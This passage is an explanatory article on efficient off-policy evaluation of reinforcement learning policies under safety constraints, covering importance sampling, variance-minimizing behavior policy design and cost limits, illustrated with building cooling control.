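# Efficient policy evaluation under safety constraints in reinforcement learning

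## What is policy evaluation, and why is accuracy expensive?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, observes a situation, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and then faces a new situation, and the process repeats. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Policy evaluation means estimating how much reward a given policy would earn on average, usually before the policy controls a real system.

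The obvious way to estimate a policy's expected return is to run the policy many times and average the returns. On a physical system this can take months, and a dangerous action causes damage even during a test. Research on efficient policy evaluation under safety constraints aims to collect data in a way that gives the same accuracy with fewer trials and does little harm.

Cooling a large building is a good running example. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe live experiments on two chiller plants, which chill the water used to cool buildings, in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. One plant served a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

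### States, actions, rewards and costs

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. In its finite-horizon form, each run (an episode) lasts a fixed number of steps, T. The model has these parts:

- The state s is what the agent observes. For Luo and colleagues it was 50 numbers, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines were on.
- The action a is what the agent chooses. At the chiller plants it was a list of 12 settings.
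- The reward r(s, a) is the immediate payoff, here minus the energy the plant used over the next five minutes.
- The transition probabilities p(s′|s, a) give the chance that each state s′ comes next, and a further distribution gives the chance of each starting state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Real sensor readings rarely satisfy this exactly, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that theirs do not.

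A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. The return G of an episode is the sum of its T rewards, and the value of the policy, J(π), is the average return over all the episodes that might happen. (Some authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor. With a fixed, finite horizon this changes little.) Two finer-grained quantities do most of the work in the theory. The state value vₜ(s) is the average reward still to come if the system is in state s at step t and follows π from there. The action value qₜ(s, a) is the same thing when the agent first takes action a and only then follows π. Each determines the other:

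qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) vₜ₊₁(s′), summing over next states s′

vₜ(s) = Σ π(a|s) qₜ(s, a), summing over actions a

No reward remains after the last step, so v is zero there. Anyone who knew r and p could work backwards from that point and compute the value exactly, without running any trials (Jiang and Li, 2015, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*). Nobody knows p for a chiller plant, and Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator either, so they had to learn from the plant itself.

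Reward alone does not capture safety. A controller can save a great deal of energy by letting the building overheat. The usual remedy is to add a cost c(s, a), a non-negative number that measures harm or risk. In the cooling example, the cost might be how many degrees the water is above its limit. The expected total cost, Jᶜ(π), is the average over episodes of the summed costs in each episode. A Markov decision process with such a cost function is called a constrained Markov decision process. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) uses this setting. Writing the costs down is hard. The chiller agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings, and the facility managers had never had to express such rules so precisely.

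### Averaging, and the price of halving the error

On-policy Monte Carlo evaluation estimates the value of a target policy π by running it for n episodes and averaging the n returns. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly J(π), though any single estimate may be too high or too low.

Suppose a single return has variance σ². The sum of n independent returns has variance nσ², and dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n. The typical error of this estimate is the square root of its variance, σ/√n. If σ = 20, then 100 episodes give a typical error of 2, 400 give an error of 1, and 1,600 give an error of 0.5. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes, and gaining one more decimal digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many.

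Guaranteed error bounds also shrink in proportion to 1/√n. If returns lie in a range of width b, Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Li apply to this problem, bounds the error after n episodes by b√(ln(2/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. For a range of width 100 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 13.6 after 100 episodes and 6.8 after 400. Jiang and Li add that such strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, but looser intervals still shrink at the same rate.

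In a video game, 1,600 episodes are nothing. Cooling is another matter. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the system that runs cooling in several Google data centers: every five minutes it takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors and chooses new settings. (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, for want of a public primary source that settles the point. Luo and colleagues call their own learning algorithm similar to it. The arithmetic is the same either way.)

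At one step every five minutes, a day has 288 steps. If one episode is one day, 100 episodes take over three months, 400 take thirteen months, and 1,600 take more than four years. A million steps take nine and a half years. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta et al., 2022) mentions intervals of up to an hour at some live facilities. At one step an hour, a million steps would take more than a century.

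Even these figures are optimistic, because σ/√n assumes independent episodes from a system that stays the same. In real plants, heat exchangers foul, sensors drift, and one hot day tends to follow another. To compare their agent with the existing controller, Luo and colleagues alternated the two daily for three months at each site, discarded the two hours after every handover, and compared only hours with similar weather and load. This was enough to measure energy savings of 9% and 13%, but not to find out which parts of their system had produced them, since every variant would have needed its own long run.

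We can shrink the error, σ/√n, by running more episodes or by reducing σ. Reducing σ is possible because the policy that collects the data can differ from the policy being evaluated.

### Correcting for having run the wrong policy

Call the policy that actually runs the behavior policy, μ. Estimating the value of π from data that another policy μ collected is off-policy evaluation. A plain average of μ's rewards would estimate the value of μ, so each reward needs a correction. Take a single decision first. The importance weight is

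ρ = π(a|s) / μ(a|s)

and the estimate from one trial is ρ times the reward. If π takes an action half the time and μ takes it a tenth of the time, each occurrence in the data has to stand for five. Statisticians call this inverse propensity scoring or importance sampling, and *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces it as far back as a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. The proof that it is unbiased takes one line, with all sums over actions:

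average of ρr under μ = Σ μ(a|s) · [π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] · r(s, a) = Σ π(a|s) r(s, a) = average of r under π

The cancellation works only where μ(a|s) is above zero. An action that μ never takes drops out of the first sum, which is harmless only if its term in the last sum is zero. The estimate therefore needs coverage, meaning that π(a|s) r(s, a) must be 0 whenever μ(a|s) = 0. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, used the stronger condition that μ give every action a nonzero probability in every state. The weaker condition, which Chen, Liu and Zhang use, is more convenient for safety because μ can leave out a dangerous action that π never takes, although it cannot leave out one that π does take and that has a nonzero reward.

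Coverage guarantees that the estimate is right on average, and says nothing about how widely it scatters. For one decision, in a state where each action always earns the same reward, the variance is

Σ π(a|s)² r(s, a)² / μ(a|s) − (Σ π(a|s) r(s, a))²

The μ in the denominator causes the trouble. For example, if action A has reward 10, action B has reward 8, and the target policy takes each half the time, the true value is 9. The table below shows what a single trial gives under different behavior policies. The last column is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance from the true value, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

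| Chance that μ takes A | Weight on A | Weight on B | Average estimate | Variance | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (on-policy) | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1.67 | 0.71 | 9 | 25 | 25 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.56 | 9 | 187 | 187 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.51 | 9 | 2,435 | 2,435 |
| 0% | none | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 25 |

At 10%, most trials produce an estimate of 4.4 and one in ten produces 50. These estimates average to 9, but it takes 187 trials to match the accuracy of one on-policy trial. In the bottom row, coverage fails and every trial gives exactly 4. The variance is therefore zero, but the estimate is wrong by 5, and collecting more data does not reduce that error.

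A policy with a lower expected cost per trial can incur a higher total cost if it makes the estimate much less accurate. Suppose that A is the risky action, with a cost of 1 each time, and that B has no cost. A cautious evaluator might choose the 10% policy, since it cuts the expected cost per trial from 0.5 to 0.1. But matching the accuracy of a single on-policy trial would then take 187 trials and a total expected cost of nearly 19, about 37 times the expected cost of running the target policy once.

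### Many decisions in a row

With T decisions, the simplest correction multiplies the whole return by the product of all T weights. This is unbiased but wasteful, because a reward at nine in the morning cannot depend on what the controller does at noon. The per-decision estimator of Precup and colleagues weights each reward only by the decisions up to that point: the first reward by ρ₀, the second by ρ₀ρ₁, and so on. Working from the end of the episode, with Ĝₜ for the estimate of the reward still to come at step t, this is

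Ĝₜ = ρₜ (Rₜ₊₁ + Ĝₜ₊₁)

where Rₜ₊₁ is the reward for the decision at step t and Ĝ is zero after the last step. Unbiasedness follows by the same backward route. If Ĝₜ₊₁ averages to vₜ₊₁ in every next state, then in state s the average of Ĝₜ is

Σ μ(a|s) · [π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] · qₜ(s, a) = Σ π(a|s) qₜ(s, a) = vₜ(s)

and so on back to the first step. Coverage now involves action values, since an action can matter for what it leads to as well as for its immediate reward: μ may skip an action only if π(a|s) qₜ(s, a) = 0.

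Long horizons are hard because the weights are multiplied together. Suppose that in every state π picks between two actions 50–50 and μ picks 40–60. This mismatch is mild, and the average squared weight for one decision is only about 1.04. Over an hour of five-minute steps, the average squared product grows to 1.6. Over a full day it reaches roughly 128,000, although the product itself still averages 1. Per-decision weighting avoids this growth for rewards early in the day, but rewards late in the day are still subject to nearly all of it. Jiang and Li warn that even the per-decision estimator's variance easily grows exponentially with the horizon.

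Per-decision weighting does not always reduce variance. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives examples in two-step problems small enough to solve by hand. Per-decision weighting cut the variance from 0.54 to 0.45 in one problem but raised it from 0.12 to 0.24 in another. The weighted rewards at different steps are correlated, and trimming the weights can change those correlations in a way that increases the overall variance.

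Another option is to accept some bias. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which limits the effect of an occasional huge weight. This usually lowers the variance, and the bias it introduces shrinks as data accumulate. MSE is the fair way to judge this tradeoff because it includes both bias and variance. Chen, Liu and Zhang keep the unbiased per-decision estimator, whose MSE equals its variance, and focus on choosing μ.

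The choice of behavior policy affects both accuracy and safety. Every behavior policy with coverage gives the right answer on average, but their variances differ enormously, and some give lower variance than running the target policy itself. They also differ in how they affect the equipment. Chen, Liu and Zhang point out that a policy built only to reduce variance might overheat a data center. The problem is to find a behavior policy with coverage that minimizes the variance of the estimate while keeping its own expected total cost, Jᶜ(μ), within an acceptable limit.

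## Why can running a different policy give a better estimate?

If we ignore the cost limit for now, a short calculation for a single decision gives the behavior policy whose estimate has the lowest variance. This is usually not the target policy.

### The best policy for one decision

Take one state again, but let the rewards be random, and write E[r²|a] for the average squared reward after action a. The earlier formula for the variance of one weighted trial becomes

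Σ π(a)² E[r²|a] / μ(a) − J(π)²

The second term does not depend on μ, so the task is to make the sum as small as possible. Raising μ(a) shrinks the term for action a, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so every other action then gets less. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality settles how to divide them:

(Σ π(a)² E[r²|a] / μ(a)) · (Σ μ(a)) ≥ (Σ π(a) √E[r²|a])²

Since Σ μ(a) = 1, the right-hand side is a floor that no behavior policy can get below. A policy reaches the floor when

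μ(a) ∝ π(a) √E[r²|a]

where ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total turns the numbers into probabilities. This is a standard result in statistics. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, prove it for fixed rewards, where √E[r²|a] is just the size of the reward, and build their method on it.

Suppose π takes each of two actions half the time, and their rewards are always 1 and 3. The true value of π is 2. An on-policy trial returns either 1 or 3, so its variance is 1. The formula gives μ = (¼, ¾), which makes the importance weights 2 and ⅔. A trial now gives 2 × 1 = 2 for the first action and ⅔ × 3 = 2 for the second, so the variance is 0 and a single trial gives the exact answer.

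The reduction in variance is smaller in real problems. If the rewards are −1 and 3, the best μ is still (¼, ¾), but each trial gives an estimate of −2 or 2, and the variance only falls from 4 to 3. Noise makes the reduction even smaller. Suppose the second action's reward is always 3, while the first action's reward averages 1 with a standard deviation of 2, so that its average square is 5. The best μ is then about (0.43, 0.57), and it only reduces the variance from 3 to 2.85. Ignoring the noise and using (¼, ¾) would give a variance of 4, which is worse than running the target policy.

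For a single decision, the most that a behavior policy can reduce the estimate's variance, compared with running π, is the variance of √E[r²|a] across the actions that π takes. If all those actions have the same root-mean-square reward, no behavior policy can reduce the variance.

### Why this is no free lunch

Using the formula requires knowing the rewards, and anyone who knows that they are 1 and 3 can calculate the value of 2 without running any trials. The same problem arises with whole episodes. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) shows that if every return is positive and the environment is deterministic, some behavior policy gives an estimate with zero variance. Under that policy, an episode with return G is G/J(π) times as likely as under the target policy. But finding it requires knowing the reward function and J(π),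 the value the evaluator is trying to estimate.

The idea still works with only a rough guess of the rewards. Here is the two-action example again, with true rewards of 1 and 3 and an evaluator who designs μ from guessed rewards.

| Guessed rewards | μ | Variance of one trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (same as on-policy) | (½, ½) | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (⅓, ⅔) | 0.125 |
| 1 and 3 (correct) | (¼, ¾) | 0 |
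| 1 and 9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | (¾, ¼) | 5.33 |

Any guess that puts the second reward between one and nine times the first gives a lower variance than on-policy evaluation. A guess in the wrong direction makes the variance more than five times as large. None of these guesses biases the estimate, since every μ in the table has coverage. So the evaluator needs some prior information about the rewards, but that information can be much less accurate than the final estimate.

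### Looking ahead in a sequence

When decisions are made in sequence, each action affects both the immediate reward and which state comes next. *ReVar* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2022) derives the best behavior policy for tree-shaped problems, in which each state after the first can be reached by only one action from one earlier state.

Their estimator averages the rewards for each action in each state, then combines these averages using the target policy's probabilities, without importance weights. For a single state, if the target policy chooses action a with probability π(a), the evaluator tries it T(a) times, and its reward has standard deviation σ(a), the variance of the estimate is Σ π(a)²σ(a)²/T(a). The variance is lowest when each action's share of trials is proportional to π(a)σ(a), a result that Mukherjee and colleagues take from Carpentier and colleagues (2015). An action's average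 reward does not affect this share. If an action always gives a reward of 3, one trial is enough to learn that, and further trials are wasted.

In a tree, the noise further down has to count too. Leaving out the discount factor, the best share of trials for action a in state s is

b(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) √(σ²(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) B(s′)²)

B(s) = Σ π(a|s) √(σ²(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) B(s′)²)

The inner sums run over next states s′, and the outer sum in B runs over actions. B(s) measures how much uncertainty state s and everything after it add to the estimate. B is zero beyond the last step, so the evaluator can compute it from the leaves of the tree back to the root.

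One of the paper's examples shows why the second term matters. The target policy chooses evenly between two actions in every state. At the root, action 1 has reward variance 400 and action 2 has 600, so considering only the immediate reward would favor action 2, with about 55% of the trials. But action 1 leads to a state where both rewards have variance 400, while action 2 leads to one where both have variance 4, so the B² values are 400 and 4. Adding these to the reward variances makes the shares at the root proportional to √800 and √604, so action 1 should get about 54% of the trials.

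### When several paths lead to one state

The recursion works because, in a tree, the number of visits to a state depends on a single earlier choice. If several paths lead to the same state, their visits add up, so how useful another trial down one path is depends on how many trials come down the others. Mukherjee and colleagues show that the best proportions then depend on themselves, so no formula can calculate them by working backward from the last step.

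Suppose, for example, that both actions at the root lead to the same noisy state. Every episode visits that state whatever the evaluator does, so the state's noise should not affect the choice at the root. The tree formula would still add the state's B² to both actions, which would push the mix toward the target policy. Mukherjee and colleagues nevertheless use the tree formula as an approximation in such problems. In a small grid world with many overlapping paths, it had a lower error than on-policy sampling.

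The difficulty comes from pooling data across episodes. The per-decision importance sampling estimator treats each episode separately, and for that estimator Liu and colleagues (the group behind the one-decision proof above) derive an exact recursion that works in any finite-horizon problem, with or without overlapping paths:

μₜ(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) √uₜ(s, a)

Here uₜ(s, a) is the sum of qₜ(s, a)², the variance of the next state's value, and the average variance of the estimate from the next state onward. The evaluator again computes uₜ backward from the last step. The last two terms require the transition probabilities, which are unknown for a chiller plant.

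As it runs, the ReVar algorithm replaces the transition probabilities with observed frequencies and each σ with an upper confidence bound, which is an estimate plus a margin that shrinks as trials accumulate. An action with few trials has a large margin, so ReVar treats it as noisy and tries it. At each step, ReVar takes the action furthest behind its target share rather than drawing one at random.

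Mukherjee and colleagues compare it with an oracle, an imaginary data collector that knows the true variances and transition probabilities. The excess error, or regret, is the MSE of ReVar minus that of the oracle. After n steps of data it shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−3/2), while the oracle's own MSE shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the price of not knowing the variances eventually becomes negligible. The proof covers only deterministic trees with known transitions. (Later papers sometimes describe ReVar as requiring known transitions altogether, but only the proof does.)

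### Searching by gradient

Hanna and colleagues posed the general problem in 2017 and called it behavior policy search. Their algorithm, Behavior Policy Gradient (BPG), starts with the target policy as its behavior policy, runs a batch of episodes, and adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the variance. The update raises the probability of each episode's actions in proportion to the square of the episode's importance-weighted return. An episode therefore has a large effect if its return is large or if the behavior policy produces it much less often than the target policy would. As such episodes become more common, their weights fall and they affect the update less.

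BPG needs complete episodes and a target policy whose parameters it can adjust, but no logged data or model of the environment. The episodes it runs while searching also count toward the final estimate, because each has its own correct weight.

How much running a different policy helps depends on the target policy. In a 4×4 grid world, Hanna and colleagues evaluated one half-trained policy and one fully trained one. They ran the search for 1,000 rounds and then collected 100 new episodes with the resulting behavior policy. Compared with using 100 on-policy episodes, this lowered the MSE by 85% for the half-trained policy and by 31% for the fully trained policy, whose returns already varied less. In another experiment, they added an action that ended the episode with a reward of 50, and varied how often the target policy took it. BPG helped most when the target policy rarely took this action,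 because on-policy episodes would then rarely include the event that dominates the average.

The main practical weakness is sensitivity to the step size, or learning rate. A step that is too large can land on a worse behavior policy, whose noisier data make the next step worse. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024) point out in *Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the learning rates in Hanna and colleagues' experiments differ by a factor of up to 100,000 between environments. Tuning the learning rate takes online trials, which the method is supposed to save. Gradient search can also get stuck at a policy that is only locally best.

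Changing the behavior policy does little to reduce variance that comes from the environment rather than from the choice of actions, and this limits every method here. Hanna and colleagues give the example of a driving task in which a rare event multiplies the rewards by 1,000 whatever the driver does.

### Correcting the sample as it grows

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took a different approach in *Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that when the target policy is run for a small sample, the action frequencies in the data don't match the policy's probabilities. A policy that takes action A 20% of the time may well take it twice in five visits to a state instead of once.

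Their example has two actions with returns 2 and 4, which the target policy takes equally often, so the true value is 3. Suppose the first three trials returned 2 twice and 4 once. If the fourth trial is on-policy, the expected average of all four is 2.75. If the evaluator deliberately takes the action that returns 4, the average is exactly 3.

Robust On-Policy Sampling (ROS) applies this idea at every step by shifting probability toward actions that are underrepresented in the data so far. It then averages the returns without importance weights. In large problems, it uses the gradient of the log-likelihood of the data instead of counting actions in each state. This gradient points toward the overrepresented actions, so ROS moves the policy's parameters one step in the opposite direction.

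In a state visited m times, the gap between the observed and intended action frequencies (measured by KL divergence) shrinks in proportion to 1/m² with ROS and 1/m with on-policy sampling. The proof assumes that the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state, and that ROS takes an infinitely large step, which means it always chooses the most underrepresented action.

ROS requires no prior knowledge of rewards. In the example with rewards 1 and 3, it would get the exact answer after two trials. It can start with no data, or it can add what is missing from an older policy's data, which helps when engineers have just updated a policy. Since its data end up with nearly the same mix of actions as the target policy, its cost per episode should also be close to the target policy's.

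ROS removes only the error that comes from unlucky choices of action. Noise in rewards and transitions remains, and when Zhong and colleagues increased the reward noise, ROS lost its advantage over on-policy sampling. ROS also requires choosing a step size. Every value they tried worked in their grid world, but the largest caused divergence on a pole-balancing task.

### Learning the formula from old logs

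Liu and colleagues' approach, Offline Data Informed evaluation (ODI), gets its rough guess from existing data, such as the years of logs that many systems have from older controllers. Estimating a policy's value from such logs alone may give a biased answer, but the logs can be good enough for designing μ, since errors in the design do not bias the estimate. Liu and Zhang presented the original version of ODI at a conference in 2024.

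To avoid estimating transition probabilities, ODI settles for a behavior policy that is optimal one step at a time. At each step it asks which action probabilities would be best if the target policy took over immediately afterward. The quantity under the square root then becomes much simpler. It is the average squared return from that point on, E[G²|s, a], and the design is

μₜ(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) √E[G²|s, a]

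This is the one-decision formula with returns in place of rewards. To learn E[G²|s, a], split the return into the immediate reward r and the rest, G′. The average of G′ is q − r, so

E[G²] = r² + 2r(q − r) + E[G′²] = (2rq − r²) + E[G′²]

The average squared return therefore follows the same kind of backward equation as an ordinary action value, except that 2rq − r² takes the place of the reward. Any algorithm that can learn action values from logs can learn this too. The procedure has four steps:

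1. Learn the action values q of the target policy from the logs.
2. Replace each logged reward r with 2rq − r².
3. Run the same learning algorithm again on the altered logs to get E[G²|s, a].
4. Multiply its square root by π(a|s), rescale to get probabilities, and run the resulting policy.

The logs can be an unordered set of single steps, each with its time, state, action, reward and next state. The steps don't have to form complete episodes, and the policies that produced them can be unknown.

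In a grid world with 27,000 states, ODI needed 540 steps to match the accuracy of 1,200 on-policy steps, and 420 with twice as much logged data. BPG and ROS each needed 990. On five simulated robots, ODI needed between 35 and 81 episodes to match 100 on-policy episodes. These counts exclude the logged data, which is fair if the logs already exist but less so if someone has to collect them for this purpose.

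Liu and colleagues show that if every learned estimate of E[G²|s, a] is within a fraction α of its true value, the guaranteed variance reduction at each step shrinks by an amount roughly proportional to α². In the example with rewards 1 and 3, errors of up to 20% preserve at least 96% of the reduction, and errors of up to 50% preserve at least 69%.

The same bound also shows that ODI can do far worse than running the target policy. Adding 100 to both rewards makes them 101 and 103. On-policy variance is still 1, and the ideal behavior policy still has a variance of 0, but the ideal policy is now almost identical to the target policy, and small departures from it add a lot of variance. If the learned value is 20% too low for the first action and 20% too high for the second, ODI is still unbiased, but its variance is about 107, compared with 1 for the target policy.

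### Choosing the estimator as well

The usual cure for this problem is to subtract a baseline. Let b(a) be a guess at the reward of action a. For one decision, the estimate becomes

ρ (r − b(a)) + Σ π(a) b(a)

The estimate stays unbiased for any guess b, because the weighted baseline subtracted in the first term has the same average as the sum that follows. With b = 100 for both actions, subtracting b turns the rewards of 101 and 103 back into 1 and 3. Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator applies this correction at every step of an episode, but they take the behavior policy as given.

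*Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation* chooses the baseline and the behavior policy together. For any baseline b, Liu and colleagues find that the best behavior policy still has the form π√u, but the first part of u changes from q² to (q − b)². The best baseline is the action value q, which removes that part and leaves only the randomness of the next state's value and the variance of the estimate later in the episode. The behavior policy therefore favors actions with uncertain consequences, much like ReVar's. The method has provably lower variance than both on-policy evaluation and ODI, but the evaluator again has to estimate q.

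### Several policies at once

Engineers often want to compare several candidate policies. Evaluating each one separately multiplies the number of trials by the number of candidates. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, design one behavior policy for all of them and reuse every trial for every candidate, each with its own importance weights. To minimize the sum of the variances for one decision with fixed rewards, the formula is

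μ(a) ∝ √(Σ πₖ(a)² r(a)²)

with the sum running over the candidate policies πₖ. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 3 again, and one candidate takes the two actions 50–50 while the other takes them 60–40. The shared μ is about (0.29, 0.71). Each trial then estimates both values with a variance of about 0.03, compared with 1 and 0.96 for separate on-policy trials.

Sharing trials works only for policies that resemble each other. If one candidate always takes the first action and the other always takes the second, a single on-policy trial of each gives its exact value, while the shared design has a variance of 3 for both. Liu and colleagues give a similarity condition under which n shared trials are at least as accurate for every candidate as n separate trials of each. The condition is conservative, since the 50–50 and 60–40 policies only just meet it even though sharing reduces their variance by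 about 97%.

Russo and Pacchiano (2025) also study data collection for several policies, using exploration that adapts as the data arrive. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, write that Russo and Pacchiano's work takes the transition probabilities as fixed. They design a behavior policy to withstand errors in those probabilities.

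### Evaluation inside learning

Many learning algorithms alternate between estimating how good the current policy is and improving it, so better estimates should also speed up learning. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) builds ODI's design into two standard algorithms, REINFORCE and Proximal Policy Optimization. A separate behavior policy collects all the data, which the algorithm uses to improve the target policy.

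This is harder than a one-off evaluation because the target policy keeps changing. Data from a few updates ago describe an outdated policy, and the behavior policy has to change too. The method trains two additional neural networks, one for the action values and one for the average squared returns, which adds settings to tune. Goodall and colleagues also cap the importance weights, accepting some bias to prevent a few huge weights from destabilizing the updates. Across their test environments, both algorithms learned at least as efficiently as the standard versions, and often more so.

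### Nothing here limits harm

None of these objectives takes safety into account. ROS is designed to match the target policy's action frequencies, and the other methods are designed to reduce variance, whatever actions that takes. The formula even favors disastrous actions, because squaring a reward removes its sign, so a reward of −100 leads to as many trials as a reward of +100.

Suppose that a target policy takes a harmless action with reward −1 on 99% of trials and a damaging one with reward −100 on the remaining 1%. The behavior policy with the lowest variance chooses each action in proportion to π√E[r²], which is 0.99 for the harmless action and 1 for the damaging one. It therefore takes the damaging action about half the time, and the variance falls from 97 to 0. An on-policy evaluator who ran 97 trials to bring the variance down to 1 would expect to cause the damage about once, so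 the low-variance design might even do less harm over a whole evaluation. But that would be luck, since the objective does not account for harm, and each trial is about fifty times as likely to do damage.

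## What counts as collecting data safely?

A low-variance policy does more harm than the target policy only when the informative actions are the costly ones. In the two-action example with rewards of 1 and 3, suppose the harm from each action is measured as a cost, 1 for the first action and 2 for the second. The target policy takes each action half the time, so its expected cost is 1.5 per trial. The zero-variance policy, (¼, ¾), has an expected cost of 1.75. If the two costs are swapped, the zero-variance policy's expected cost drops to 1.25, making it both safer and more accurate than the target policy.

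Even then, the informative policy can have a lower total cost because it needs fewer trials. One trial of the zero-variance policy has an expected cost of 1.75, while ten on-policy trials have an expected total cost of 15 and still leave a variance of 0.1. A limit on the cost per trial could therefore rule out the evaluation with the lower total cost. Such a limit still makes sense when harm concentrated in one trial is worse than the same amount spread over several. For example, tenants may tolerate ten slightly warm days better than one very hot day.

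### Limits relative to the target policy

Chen and colleagues start with a bound on the total expected cost:

Jᶜ(μ) ≤ (1 + ε) Jᶜ(π)

The tolerance ε is the extra expected cost that the evaluator will accept, as a fraction of the target policy's expected cost. With action costs of 1 and 2, a behavior policy that takes the second action with probability m has an expected cost of 1 + m, so m can be at most 0.5 + 1.5ε, which is 0.5 for ε = 0 and 0.65 for ε = 0.1. The zero-variance policy is permitted only if ε is at least 1/6. The target policy always satisfies the bound, so at least one policy with coverage is always permitted.

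A bound on the total lets a policy do more harm in one situation if it does less in another. Suppose half the days are mild and half are hot, and the target policy's expected costs are 1 on mild days and 3 on hot days, for an average of 2. A behavior policy with expected costs of 2.5 on mild days and 1 on hot days averages 1.75. It satisfies the bound, although it does two and a half times as much harm as the target on mild days.

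Chen and colleagues find the total bound very hard to optimize directly, and their method imposes the same bound from every state instead:

vᶜₜ(s; μ) ≤ (1 + ε) vᶜₜ(s; π) for every state s and step t

Here vᶜₜ(s; μ) is the expected cost still to come when μ runs from state s at step t. Averaging this bound over the starting states gives the bound on the total, so the per-state bound is at least as strict. It rules out the policy that does extra harm on mild days. If the target policy would incur no cost from some state, the behavior policy can't incur any there either, however large ε is. This can reduce accuracy, since the evaluator can no longer accept more risk in some states in exchange for less in others.

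*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a fixed ceiling on expected cost, Jᶜ(μ) ≤ d, as one of the most popular limits in the field. It needs no reference policy, but Chen and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to meet. In the example, no policy has an expected cost below 1. A ceiling of exactly 1 permits only the first action, so coverage fails and every trial gives 0.5 instead of the true value of 2. A ceiling of 1.1 allows unbiased estimates, but the lowest variance it permits is about 19, compared with 1 for on-policy evaluation.

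### Limits relative to a baseline

Other work compares the behavior policy with a baseline policy π₀ that is already in use. Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, treat low reward as the harm to avoid and require

J(μ) ≥ (1 − ε) J(π₀) for every possible reward function

The evaluator doesn't know which actions pay well, so the bound has to hold in every case. For one decision with non-negative rewards, this is equivalent to a floor on the probability of each action:

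μ(a) ≥ (1 − ε) π₀(a) for every action a

If μ satisfies all the floors, multiplying each floor by its action's reward and summing gives the bound on J. If μ violates the floor for some action, the bound fails when only that action earns a reward.

Suppose the baseline takes the first action 80% of the time and the second 20%, and ε = 0.1. The evaluator must then take the first action at least 72% of the time and the second at least 18%, so it can only choose how to divide the remaining 10%. In general, this limit lets the evaluator run any policy on a fraction ε of trials if the baseline runs on the rest.

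Existing data can loosen the limit considerably, because Wan and colleagues then require the bound to hold only for reward functions consistent with the data. If the evaluator knew that the first action's reward was 1 and the second's was 3, the baseline would earn 1.4 on average and the behavior policy would have to earn at least 1.26. Any policy that takes the second action at least 13% of the time would meet that requirement.

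A further option is to limit a running total. Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, use a safety value, for which higher is safer. Write S(μ) for the expected safety value of an episode under μ. If the evaluator runs policies μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the requirement is

S(μ₁) + … + S(μₖ) ≥ (1 − ε) k S(π₀) after every episode k

For example, if the baseline's safety value is 10 and ε = 0.1, the total safety value must always be at least 9 times the number of episodes run so far. A risky policy with a safety value of 4 can't run first. Each baseline episode adds 1 to the margin above this minimum, and each episode of the risky policy subtracts 5, so the risky policy can run once after five baseline episodes.

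This form of limit comes from Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, who imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but must never fall more than 10% behind its usual revenue. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the expected reward in each round must be at least 1 − ε times the baseline's. Under that rule, extra reward from earlier rounds can't offset a later loss, so the risky policy could never run.

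Limits stated as a fraction of the baseline's reward or safety value depend on where zero is. At the chiller plants, the reward is minus the energy used. If the baseline's value is −100, a floor of 90% of that value is −90, which the baseline itself doesn't meet. Adding 200 to every return makes the baseline's value 100 and the floor 90, which allows 10% more energy use than the baseline. Adding 1,000 instead makes them 900 and 810, which allows 90% more. An evaluator who sets ε = 0.1 also has to specify the quantity that ε is a fraction of.

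### Averages, single runs and timing

| Limit | Reference policy | On average or in each run? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected cost | Target | Average | Every episode |
| Expected cost from every state | Target | Average over what follows each state | Every step |
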